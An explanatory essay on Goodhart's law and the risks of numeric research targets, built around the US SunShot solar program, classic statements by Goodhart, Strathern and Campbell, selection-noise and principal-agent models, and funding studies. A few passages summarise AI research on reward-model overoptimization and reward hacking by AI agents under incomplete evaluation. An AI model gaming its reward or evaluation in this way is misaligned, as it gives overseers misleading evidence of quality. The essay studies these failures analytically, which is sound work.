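# Goodhart risks when quantitative targets define research missions

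## What does it mean for a number to define a research mission?

Some research programs define their goal as a number to reach by a certain date. The SunShot Initiative, a solar energy program of the US Department of Energy, is a clear example. On February 4, 2011, Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy, set out its goal of cutting the total cost of solar energy systems by about 75 percent before the end of the decade. For utility-scale plants, which feed the grid, that meant roughly $1 per watt, or about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Solar power at that price could compete with other sources of energy without subsidies, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Pursues SunShot Initiative to Achieve Cost Competitive Solar Energy by 2020* (2011).

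On September 12, 2017, the Energy Department declared its utility-scale solar goal met, about three years ahead of schedule. *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) reported that the average price of utility-scale solar power had fallen to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The department's 2020 goals for residential and commercial systems had not yet been met, according to its summary of the program, *The SunShot Initiative*.

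Funders like numerical goals because they give many separate teams a common target. Critics suspect that the number also distorts the research, so that the figure improves but the outcome people wanted does not. This suspicion is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. People on both sides often conflate quite different uses of numbers, so it helps to define the terms first.

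### Metrics, targets and proxies

A metric is a quantity that someone measures, such as the cost of building a solar plant per watt of capacity. A target is a value of a metric that a program promises to reach, usually by a date, such as $1 per watt by 2020. SunShot had two metrics for its utility-scale goal, dollars per watt and cents per kilowatt-hour. The second is a levelized cost of energy, which is the lifetime cost of the plant divided by the electricity it produces, with both discounted to the present. The 2017 declaration used cents per kilowatt-hour.

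A proxy is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Test scores, for example, stand in for knowledge (University of Bonn interview, 2023). Students and teachers may find ways to raise the scores without anyone learning more.

Whether SunShot's metric was a proxy depends on the goal. Dollars per watt measures the cost of solar power about as directly as any metric could. But Chu also hoped that the program would rebuild American manufacturing and restore US leadership in the solar market, and the cost of a plant is a rather weak proxy for those goals. A developer who reached $1 per watt with imported panels would fully meet the target without helping American factories.

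A research portfolio is the set of projects a funder supports and the money each receives. SunShot's covered solar cells and arrays, electronics that optimize an installation's performance, manufacturing processes, and the design and permitting of installations. A target does not determine the portfolio, so somebody still has to decide how much of the 75 percent should come from better cells and how much from faster permits. Most worries about numeric missions concern how people make that decision as a deadline approaches.

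### A mission, a contract and a career

SunShot's number defined the whole mission. The European Union (2024) has written this kind of program into law. The regulation behind Horizon Europe, its main research fund, describes a mission as a portfolio of research activities that pursues "a measurable goal that could not be achieved through individual actions" within a set time. One of the resulting missions aims to improve the lives of more than 3 million people by 2030 through cancer prevention and treatment, with €378.2 million from Horizon Europe (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Introduction to EU Missions*). The number is exact, but the metric is much looser than dollars per watt because someone has to decide what counts as an improved life.

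A number can also appear in a single contract as part of a milestone, which is a result due by a set date. When the Department of Energy announced up to $82 million for new solar research in September 2017, it offered the money as cooperative agreements with "go/no-go technical milestones" and substantial federal oversight. A team that misses such a milestone may lose its funding, but the mission continues.

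Administrators also use indicators, such as counts of papers and citations, to judge researchers after the work is done. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about this kind of assessment in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the growing scrutiny of British universities for their teaching, research and administration. No one has to promise a particular value in advance, but researchers know the assessment is coming and adapt to it.

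Quantitative targets differ in who can change the number, so evidence about one kind may not apply to another. SunShot's price was a market average that no single laboratory could shift much. One team largely controls whether a contract milestone is met, and researchers control the publication counts on which their promotions depend. Proof that scientists inflate their citation counts therefore does not show that a cost target for solar power will go wrong, though writers on metrics often infer the second from the first without comment.

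In practice the uses connect, since an agency with a mission target will usually break it down into smaller numbers. US law encourages this. *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011), a section of the U.S. Code that Congress rewrote in January 2011, a month before SunShot began, requires each agency to set performance goals in quantifiable form, with milestones, a "balanced set" of indicators and an account of how the agency will check its data. Where a number is not feasible, the Office of Management and Budget may let an agency describe in words both a minimally effective program and a successful one, precisely enough for an outsider to judge which it has. A US research agency can therefore ask for an exception when a number fits its work badly.

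### Why funders want a number

In *Increasing the Value of Federal Investigator-Initiated Research through Agency Impact Goals* (Federation of American Scientists, December 2025), Neil Thakur proposes that each major division of a US science agency adopt a measurable goal for its effect on people's lives and devote part of its budget to reaching it. For the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, he suggests starting with 20 percent.

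Thakur's most persuasive argument is about accountability. Agencies now spread money across every high-scoring application in a field. When they ask Congress for more, they pick out a handful of successes from tens of thousands of projects and leave out the failures and the years of waiting. An agency that announces its goal and timetable beforehand gives up most of its freedom to choose what counts as success. The Department of Energy could not have set a target of $1 per watt in 2011 and then quietly presented some other achievement in 2020. Thakur also points out that agencies already use the number of projects they fund as a working measure of success. If he is right, agencies without a numeric mission are often left with a worse measure.

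One argument for focus is that a goal defined by how many patients get better would change what reviewers look for. NIH scores an application on its likely influence on a research field, and researchers advance their careers through novel work, so nobody in the process is directly responsible for whether patients get better.

A mission differs most from a collection of grants in how it coordinates projects. Thakur gives the example of a goal to reduce the burden of major depression. Under a single plan, one group of projects would work on delivering existing treatments to everyone who needs them, another would develop and test new medications, and a third would pursue basic biology that might take decades to produce benefits. SunShot's single cost figure similarly helped coordinate work across disciplines. Ten cents per watt saved on permitting counted as much as ten cents saved on the cell,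 so officials could compare otherwise unrelated projects.

A numerical target also makes it clear when a program should end, which is otherwise hard to say. Once the Department of Energy had declared its utility-scale goal met, it could turn new funding toward grid reliability, resilience and storage.

Some of Thakur's evidence is weaker. He notes that US spending on health research seems unrelated to lifespan, but lifespan depends on many things besides research. He also cites a comparison of 68 countries in which Americans' rating of scientists ranked seventh for integrity but only sixteenth for acting in the public interest. That may well be a reason to try something new, but it doesn't show that numeric goals would help.

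Thakur also acknowledges that NIH buys so much research that people may stop working on an idea when it declines to fund it. His example is the agency's strong preference for one theory of Alzheimer's disease. He proposes stating goals as effects on people and not favoring any one theory or discipline. But he presents the Alzheimer's case as a hazard of large funders in general and attributes it to biased grant selection, and his account includes no numeric target. Since a portfolio can narrow for other reasons, anyone who blames a target for narrowing one has to ask what the funder would have done without it.

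### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell wrote

Goodhart's remark was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to choose the definition whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. Goodhart recalled in an encyclopedia entry on *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

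Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to the paper on British monetary policy that he gave at its conference. A later reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the paper as a review of Britain's "troublesome" experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971.

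The best-known version is Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the British upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell them apart. She credited the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin with applying Goodhart's name to the idea. *Goodhart's Law*, a later glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, defines it even more loosely, as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behavior. This is much broader than anything Goodhart said in Sydney.

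The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from studying social programs. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. The published text, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), contains what he called "pessimistic laws". The more any quantitative social indicator "is used for social decision-making", he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

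These statements make different claims, though people often treat them as one law. Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities. The link between money and incomes could fail even if the money supply figures were perfectly accurate and no one cheated. Strathern was writing about the measure itself. Read literally, her sentence means that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target, which is too strong, since many targets remain somewhat informative. Campbell treated the problem as a matter of degree, and he thought that a few heavily used figures, such as the US cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to it.

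Unlike the other two statements, Campbell's covers damage to the activity as well as to the number. In his example, superiors judged American police departments by the share of crimes they solved. Some burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. This distorted both the crime figures and the sentencing. The equivalent in research would be a program that does the wrong experiments and reports misleading progress. However, Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", and his main illustrations come from policing, schools, factories and war.

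In current usage, Goodhart's law is the tendency of a metric to stop tracking the goal once people are rewarded for moving the metric. Later writers have built formal models of how that happens.

### The suspected distortions

Critics describe three ways a numerical target can distort a research mission. One is a drift toward incremental research, which improves an existing approach by small, fairly predictable steps. A manager with a 2020 deadline has good reason to prefer a project that will almost certainly save a cent per watt over one that might replace the whole technology in 2035. Campbell described a similar effect in an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

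A numerical target can also lead people to neglect qualities that nobody measures. Campbell's example was the Soviet nail factory, which made the largest nails when planners set its goal by weight and the smallest when they set it by number. Customers didn't get the mix they needed in either case, even though no one had to lie. A solar program that counts only dollars per watt might similarly give too little attention to how long the panels last.

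Gaming means raising the reported value of a metric without a matching gain in the goal. In Texarkana, a school program paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this. Goodhart's entry contains a less familiar warning that the authority in charge may not want to find out. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behavior or overlook manipulation by others to claim a success. An agency that has promised Congress a number by a certain year has the same incentive.

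## Why does a sensible target come apart from its goal?

Some targets fail because people cheat, but a target can also fail to serve its goal when everyone involved is honest. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted both types of failure into four categories. They start with a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal and therefore accepts anything that scores above a cutoff on a proxy, much as a funding agency might support every proposal above a certain grade.

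### Noise, extremes, causes and adversaries

Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. High scores reflect luck as well as merit, so selecting the highest scores also selects strongly for luck. For example, a funder that backs the ten battery labs with the best pilot results may choose several that were just lucky.

Extremal failure happens when people push a metric beyond the range in which they learned how it relates to the goal. The relationship they learned may have been only approximate, with an error too small to notice at ordinary values, or the relationship itself may change past some point. A solar funder might see that thinner cells cost less and last just as long, then keep funding thinner ones until they crack in the first storm.

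In causal failure, the decision-maker changes the proxy, or something linked to it, but the change doesn't affect the goal. For example, a funder might notice that the best institutes own electron microscopes, buy one for every institute and get no better research. This can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but building many in one place slows the wind.

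Adversarial failure involves someone whose aims differ from the decision-maker's and who knows what the decision-maker measures. If a funder paid clinics for each patient they enrolled in a trial, some clinics might enroll people who didn't have the disease. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" in this category. The cobra effect is named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

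An adversary often works through one of the other mechanisms, and real programs can suffer from several at once. Distinguishing them is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, averaging three pilot runs instead of relying on one reduces the effect of luck on a funder's scores, but it doesn't stop a clinic from enrolling healthy people.

### What noise costs a funder

Regressional failure is the easiest to work out exactly. Let G be the true value of a project and M its measured value, with

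M = G + noise.

Suppose that G and the noise are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. Among projects that score exactly m, G and the noise have the same expected value, because they have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way. These expected values add up to m, so each is m/2. A project that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

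When the true value G and the noise have unequal variances, a project with score m has an expected true value of m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). If the noise has a third of the variance of the true value, a project's expected true value is three quarters of its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper about training AI models on an imperfect measure of quality, gives a more general version of this formula.

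A funder who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the projects it selects, but selecting by score is still a reasonable choice. When the variances of true value and noise are both 1, the top tenth of projects by score have an average true value of 1.24 and the top hundredth 1.88, compared with zero for projects picked at random. Stricter selection therefore still raises the average true value. If the funder could observe true value directly, its top hundredth would average 2.67, so it loses about 30 percent of the possible gain to noise.

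Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid this kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, suggests that it is the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Both claims seem right. A funder who knows the variances can halve every score to get an accurate forecast, but the ranking stays the same, so the funder picks the same projects. The correction changes decisions only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a project with a noiseless score of 3 should beat one that scores 4 with the noise assumed above, because the correction halves the 4 to 2.

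Strathern's statement that a target ceases to be a good measure is almost literally true in this model. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all projects but only about 0.30 within the top 1%, and it falls toward zero as the cutoff rises. Yet the average true value of the selected projects keeps rising, so a metric can be well worth using to find the finalists even if it is nearly useless for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of falling correlation and rising value benign.

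### When harder selection stops paying

This reassuring result depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. They are still rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but more common. If the noise has a heavier tail than the true value, an extremely high score is most likely due to a large error rather than a high true value.

Suppose 10,000 proposals have the normal scores described above, except that ten applicants, no better or worse than the rest, each gained 20 points by misplacing a decimal point. A funder that supports the top ten proposals will choose those ten and do no better than a lottery. A funder that supports the top thousand will also fund the ten mistakes, but its projects will have an average true value of about 1.23.

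Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the cutoff rises without limit, the expected true value of the candidates that clear it falls back to the average of all candidates. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit instead.

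El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the expected value of the goal changes as selection gets stricter. In one case, where the goal had a maximum value and the errors followed a power law, which has a heavy tail, the expected value rose at first and then dropped sharply. Their rough rule is that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across all candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top 49 percent. At 0.99 it is 14 percent, and a funder would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1 percent safely.

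Few funders could meet that standard, but the rule shouldn't be applied to every metric. When the noise followed a bell curve, the top 1% of candidates beat the top 10% even though the metric's correlation with the goal was only 0.71. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true value has a heavier tail than the error, the metric becomes an excellent guide at the very top. Even when the error had the heavier tail, a heavy-tailed goal allowed much stricter selection before damage appeared. In one such example, it appeared only when selection took about one candidate in four million. A funder looking for rare projects worth hundreds of times the average may therefore be able to select quite strictly, provided that its metric reflects their value.

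Noise that is independent of quality can also do only limited harm. A better project always has at least as good a chance of clearing the cutoff as a worse one, so the selected group cannot be worse on average than one chosen by lottery, although stricter selection can do worse than milder selection. Selection can do worse than a lottery only if the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another case, in which the goal falls to its minimum. Something similar could happen in research if the weakest projects also had the most room for wild claims.

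These theorems do not show whether the errors in grant scores or cost forecasts have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two AI reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that as training pushed such a score up, a more trusted measure of quality first rose and then fell, which cannot happen with bell-curve noise alone. The paper attributes most of the decline to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the same holds for research metrics, funders should worry less about random error in the scores than about how far a program has moved from the conditions in which people chose the metric.

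Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Their paper is about AI systems, but a funder has the same problem unless it has a second way to check progress toward the goal.

### A team with two tasks

In the selection models, the projects stay the same while the funder chooses among them, but real researchers change what they do in response to rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic model of this response. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

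A simplified version of the model can describe a research team. Let a be the team's effort on work that the target measures, such as reducing cost per watt, and let b be its effort on unmeasured work, such as finding out how long the panels last. The funder pays a reward of w for each unit of a. Nobody pays for b, but the team cares about it anyway, and s stands for the strength of that inner motivation. The effort costs the team

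½(a² + b²) + γab.

The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If γ is positive, doing more of one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same people's time. If γ is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier.

The team chooses a and b to maximize wa + sb minus this cost. It will add effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

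w = a + γb

s = b + γa

Substituting b = s − γa into the equation for w, and doing the same the other way round for b, gives

a = (w − γs)/(1 − γ²)

b = (s − γw)/(1 − γ²)

When γ is positive, a higher w raises a and lowers b. This happens even if the team is hardworking and honest. The team still cares about durability as much as before, but each hour it spends on durability now means giving up more reward.

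Suppose γ = 0.5, s = 1, and the value to society is a + 3b, so unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work. If the funder raises w from 1 to 1.8, measured work rises from 0.67 to 1.73 and unmeasured work falls from 0.67 to 0.13. Total value falls from 2.67 to 2.13, while the program's progress reports would show measured work more than doubling.

The result depends heavily on γ, as the same pay rise shows at three different values:

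| γ | Reward w | Measured work a | Unmeasured work b | Value a + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.07 | 2.53 | 10.67 |

At γ = 0.2 the team still neglects durability somewhat, but the gain in measured work more than makes up for it. So evidence that a target reduced some unmeasured activity is not enough to show that the target did harm. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth v times a unit of measured work, and the team is doing some of both, a higher reward lowers total value only when γv is greater than 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general form of this condition and note that when it holds, the best reward for the measured task can even be negative.

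At γ = −0.5, the target improves both the measured and the unmeasured work. This could happen if a team built a better test rig to reduce costs and could also use it to study durability. In the model, the target also does no harm when s is zero, since the team would never have done the unmeasured work anyway. A funder can sometimes remove the conflict by giving the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with stronger incentives for the first.

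Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best incentive is none. Suppose a builder can move effort freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and working carefully, which the customer cannot, and that the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for speed would then lead the builder to put all his effort into speed, so a fixed fee is best. They use this to explain why contracts often reward timely completion in commercial construction, where buyers are better able to specify and check quality, but seldom do in home remodeling. By the same reasoning, a funder could safely offer a large reward for lowering the cost of a component that it can test thoroughly, but not for lowering the cost of one whose reliability it will learn about only after ten years.

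The model makes the strong assumptions that rewards rise in a straight line with measured output and that the team understands its own costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their approach seems best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, as with piece rates and sales commissions. A research mission may last a decade, during which teams learn and someone may find a way to measure what was unmeasurable at the start. The simplified version above also treats inner motivation as fixed, and its value figures leave out what the effort costs the team. Most of the evidence in the 1991 paper comes from business. For instance, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but is little help in estimating γ in a laboratory.

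Economists and computer scientists have recently applied the model to AI. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) uses a version of it for machine-learning contests, where entrants divide their effort between creative work and mechanical work that raises the score. AI has made the mechanical work easier, and entrants do too much of it. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) proved that under their assumptions, an AI agent with limited effort will put too little into any quality that its evaluation leaves out. They also showed that a quality the evaluation includes can suffer if it carries too little weight. "Too little" effort here means less than in the best possible allocation. The theorem shows that an incomplete evaluation always leads to a worse result than that allocation, which is a much weaker claim than that the agent would do better without the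 evaluation. Critics of research targets sometimes overlook this difference.

### Grant proposals as proxies

In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (February 2026), Heimo Müller of the Medical University of Graz applies Goodhart's law to the usual way of funding research, in which panels choose among written proposals. He draws on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and evaluator. A panel has to decide before the knowledge exists, so it relies on proxies such as publication records, preliminary data, detailed work plans and institutional reputation. Applicants learn which features succeed and supply more of them. Müller argues that funding therefore increasingly rewards "representability", meaning how well a project looks under evaluation. An applicant who admits that the outcome is unknown scores worse than one with a firm list of deliverables.

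He thinks three trends are making this worse. Researchers hire professional proposal writers, AI can now produce a polished application cheaply, and agencies are short of qualified reviewers. The shortage is partly due to conflict-of-interest rules, which exclude many of the people who know a specialized field best. Reviewers who know the field less well have to rely more on presentation, which proposal writers and AI improve.

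A consortium can also become too large for all its partners to really work together, since 10 partners have 45 possible pairings and 50 have 1,225. Müller hypothesizes that above about 35 partners, integration exists mainly in documents.

Müller offers an insider's account without new data, and parts of it are weakly supported. As evidence that professional writers have an advantage, he cites a consultancy's advertised success rate of 65 percent in one European program, roughly three times the average, but this is a marketing claim, and a consultancy can choose its clients. He also argues that better evaluation criteria only make the optimization more elaborate, which is too sweeping because any reduction in noise improves selection in the noise model. His argument holds only where applicants can adapt to new criteria about as fast as agencies write them.

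The two-task model also gives a reason to doubt that AI will make everything worse. If writing a proposal takes an afternoon instead of two months, it takes less of a scientist's time away from research. Panels might then choose less well, but scientists might get more done.

One remedy Müller discusses is partial randomization, in which reviewers screen the proposals and a lottery decides among those too close to rank reliably. In the noise model, this would reduce the average true value of funded proposals by a fairly small amount. With the equal variances used earlier, funding a random half of the top 2 percent would give an average true value of 1.71, compared with 1.88 for funding the top 1 percent. That loss might well be worth accepting if the lottery led applicants to spend less time polishing their proposals.

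## Do numeric targets favor incremental research?

Suppose a solar program has a few years left before its deadline and money for one more project. Project A has a 90 percent chance of cutting the cost of solar electricity by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour before the deadline. Project B has a 10 percent chance of cutting it by 2 cents before the deadline and a 30 percent chance of cutting it by 4 cents after the deadline.

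A manager who looks only at the target will compare expected savings before the deadline, which are 0.9 cents for A and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 cents for B, and choose A. If later savings count too, B is worth 0.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.4 cents and A is still worth 0.9. The manager has therefore chosen the worse project, despite acting honestly and calculating correctly.

Choosing A isn't always a distortion, though, because people would rather have cheap electricity sooner. B is better only if a cent saved after the deadline is worth at least 58 percent of a cent saved before it. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, B's later savings must arrive within about eight years of A's. A funder who expected to wait fifteen years for B's later savings could reasonably prefer A even without a deadline.

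The choice also depends on how far the program is from its target. If it needs 1 more cent, A has a 90 percent chance of success and B has a 10 percent chance. If it needs 2 more cents and can afford only one project, A can't reach the target, so a manager who cares only about the target should gamble on B. With money for two projects, the manager would instead choose two independent projects like A, whose savings add up and which have an 81 percent chance of both succeeding. So a target should lead managers to choose small steps when enough of them can reach it in time, and gambles when they can't.

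### Evidence from science funding

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies how funding affects what biomedical scientists do, using the fact that some funders wait much longer for results than others. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, appoints individual scientists, usually for five years at first, and lets them change their line of work. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project with predefined deliverables. NIH is also less forgiving of failure when deciding on renewals.

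Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH funding. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, then weighted the rest so that the prize winners resembled the Hughes scientists in field, career stage and earlier success. Their preferred estimates compare how each group's output changed after the Hughes appointments.

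Appointment as a Hughes scientist raised output of papers by 39 percent, and output of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The Hughes scientists also changed topics more than the comparison group did, with about 10 percent less overlap between the keywords on their papers before and after appointment.

The timing fits Project B. The two groups performed about equally well for three years after appointment, and the Hughes scientists did better only after four or five. A funder who compared the groups at year three would have concluded that the extra freedom had not helped. Hughes seems to have judged early results leniently. It ended about 16 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements predicted renewal only at the second review.

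The evidence that Hughes scientists took more risks is somewhat weaker than it looks. They published 35 percent more "flops", papers that ranked lower in citations than any they had published before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as a sign of riskier bets, but they counted flops, not flops per paper. Total output rose by a similar percentage, so the share of papers that flopped may hardly have changed. The keywords and the disproportionate rise in top papers are better evidence of exploration.

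Hughes scientists also had generous budgets and received unusually detailed feedback, so the study can't isolate the effect of a longer deadline. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The results may also reflect the selection committee's skill at spotting people who were about to branch out. Azoulay and colleagues warn against reading their results as a critique of NIH, because only exceptional scientists are eligible for Hughes appointments and nobody knows how well the program would work on a larger scale.

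Researchers can also evade a cautious funder. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When NIH renewed his grant in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. But Capecchi believed NIH would have abruptly ended his funding if he had lacked good data by the renewal, and most scientists in his position would probably have followed the advice.

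A short deadline can also make novel work look worse than it is. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) traced citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001, across all disciplines, to examine how a paper's novelty relates to its later influence. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher when the combination was harder to make.

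Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles had more potential for major influence but took longer to be recognized. Over a short period, these articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They also tended to appear in journals with a lower-than-expected impact factor, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. A funder who ranked scientists by recent citations would therefore tend to penalize novelty, even if the counts were accurate and the funder had no prejudice against new ideas.

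Unusual pairs of journals are only a proxy for originality. Citations also depend on what other scientists think of the work, whereas a new kind of solar cell that is already cheaper than silicon will show up in a cost metric at once, whatever they think of it. The finding therefore applies to cost targets only for technology that is still expensive at the deadline and would become cheap later.

Funders can also steer research by topic. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* summarizes a Research on Research Institute study of grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. The researchers compared targeted grants, for topics the funder had chosen, with grants for topics scientists had proposed themselves, looking at what the scientists published before, during and after each grant. They found no clear evidence that targeted grants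 led to larger or more sudden changes of topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the scientists' work as a whole changed gradually, and by about as much under either kind of grant.

The study's data are extensive. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes an earlier version that also covered a Danish foundation and included more than 10,000 targeted grants and more than 80,000 others. But the study looked only at publications, so it would miss a program that mainly produced patents or contracts.

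*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. After winning a grant, scientists moved closer to its topic than similar scientists in a comparison group did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that deliberately recruits newcomers to the field, and smaller for general calls. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the European study compared one kind of grant with another. Program design also seems to matter a great deal, as both teams suggest.

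*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that research has less impact when scientists leave familiar areas, and it favors giving a topic's funding to people who already work on it. A manager with a deadline has an even stronger reason to fund these specialists, because they can start at once. But they will probably continue with the approaches they know.

None of these studies tests a mission target directly. Hughes and NIH differ in patience and flexibility, citation counts measure finished work, and a call for research on water management sets a topic but no numeric target. The Norwegian and Swiss study also would not detect scientists taking smaller steps on the same topic. The studies make the example of Projects A and B plausible, but finding out what officials chose under a target requires looking at how their program spent its money.

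### How SunShot divided its money

SunShot's officials were openly impatient with incremental research, and they used a numeric target to try to push researchers beyond it. In *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies* (2012), a set of US Department of Energy slides for an advisory board, they criticized earlier government work on cadmium telluride, a material for thin-film solar cells. The efficiency of these cells had stagnated for about ten years, and the slides described the laboratory's focus in that period as "incremental improvements". The team set a goal of 23 percent efficiency instead.

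The program spent nearly $900 million in its first three years, according to the US Department of Energy's *Tackling Challenges in Solar* (2014). It had teams for photovoltaics (panels that turn light directly into electricity), concentrating solar power (mirrors that collect heat to run a turbine), grid connection, commercialization, and "soft costs" such as permits and financing.

The department divided its photovoltaics money mainly by stage of development, so its accounts do not give a single share for silicon. Tinker (2018), in *Photovoltaics Subprogram*, listed the size of the research programs, and a 2011 fact sheet from the US Department of Energy gave the manufacturing awards:

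| Program | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Photovoltaics, 2011 and 2014 | $23 million and $15 million | New materials and cell designs |
| Foundational Program to Advance Cell Efficiency, 2011 and 2013 | $30 million and $16 million | Better cells from established materials |
| National laboratories, 2013–15 | $95 million | Established and new materials, testing |
| Manufacturing partnerships, awarded by October 2011 | $110 million | Cheaper production of panels |

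Established materials received $46 million from the four competitive research calls, and new ones received $38 million. This split is only a rough guide to the balance between safe and risky work. The established materials included silicon, cadmium telluride and two other families of semiconductors (Jones-Albertus 2014, *Photovoltaics R&D*), and some of the next-generation projects used silicon in new ways. Manufacturing received more than the four research calls combined. Officials who thought only about the deadline might have chosen a similar emphasis, although SunShot also aimed to rebuild American manufacturing.

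Concentrating solar research is harder to classify as incremental or not. The 2012 slides listed $18.3 million in unspent money from earlier years for a research call in this area. The call was for "highly disruptive" technology that could reach 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by the end of the decade, with receivers hotter than 650°C and power cycles more than 50 percent efficient. These were ambitious engineering goals, but they had the same deadline as the targets for panels.

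The exploratory projects were small. In 2011 the US Department of Energy divided $22.2 million among 23 next-generation projects, or just under $1 million each, according to its *DOE SunShot Initiative Accelerates Development of Cost-Competitive Solar Technologies*. Some were very unlikely to affect prices by 2020. The University of California, Irvine received $1.2 million to build a prototype cell from iron pyrite with an efficiency of at least 10 percent, while SunShot's target for a finished panel was 20 percent. The project's description still presented pyrite as a pathway to the SunShot cost targets, which suggests that researchers could continue exploratory work if they justified it in terms of those targets.

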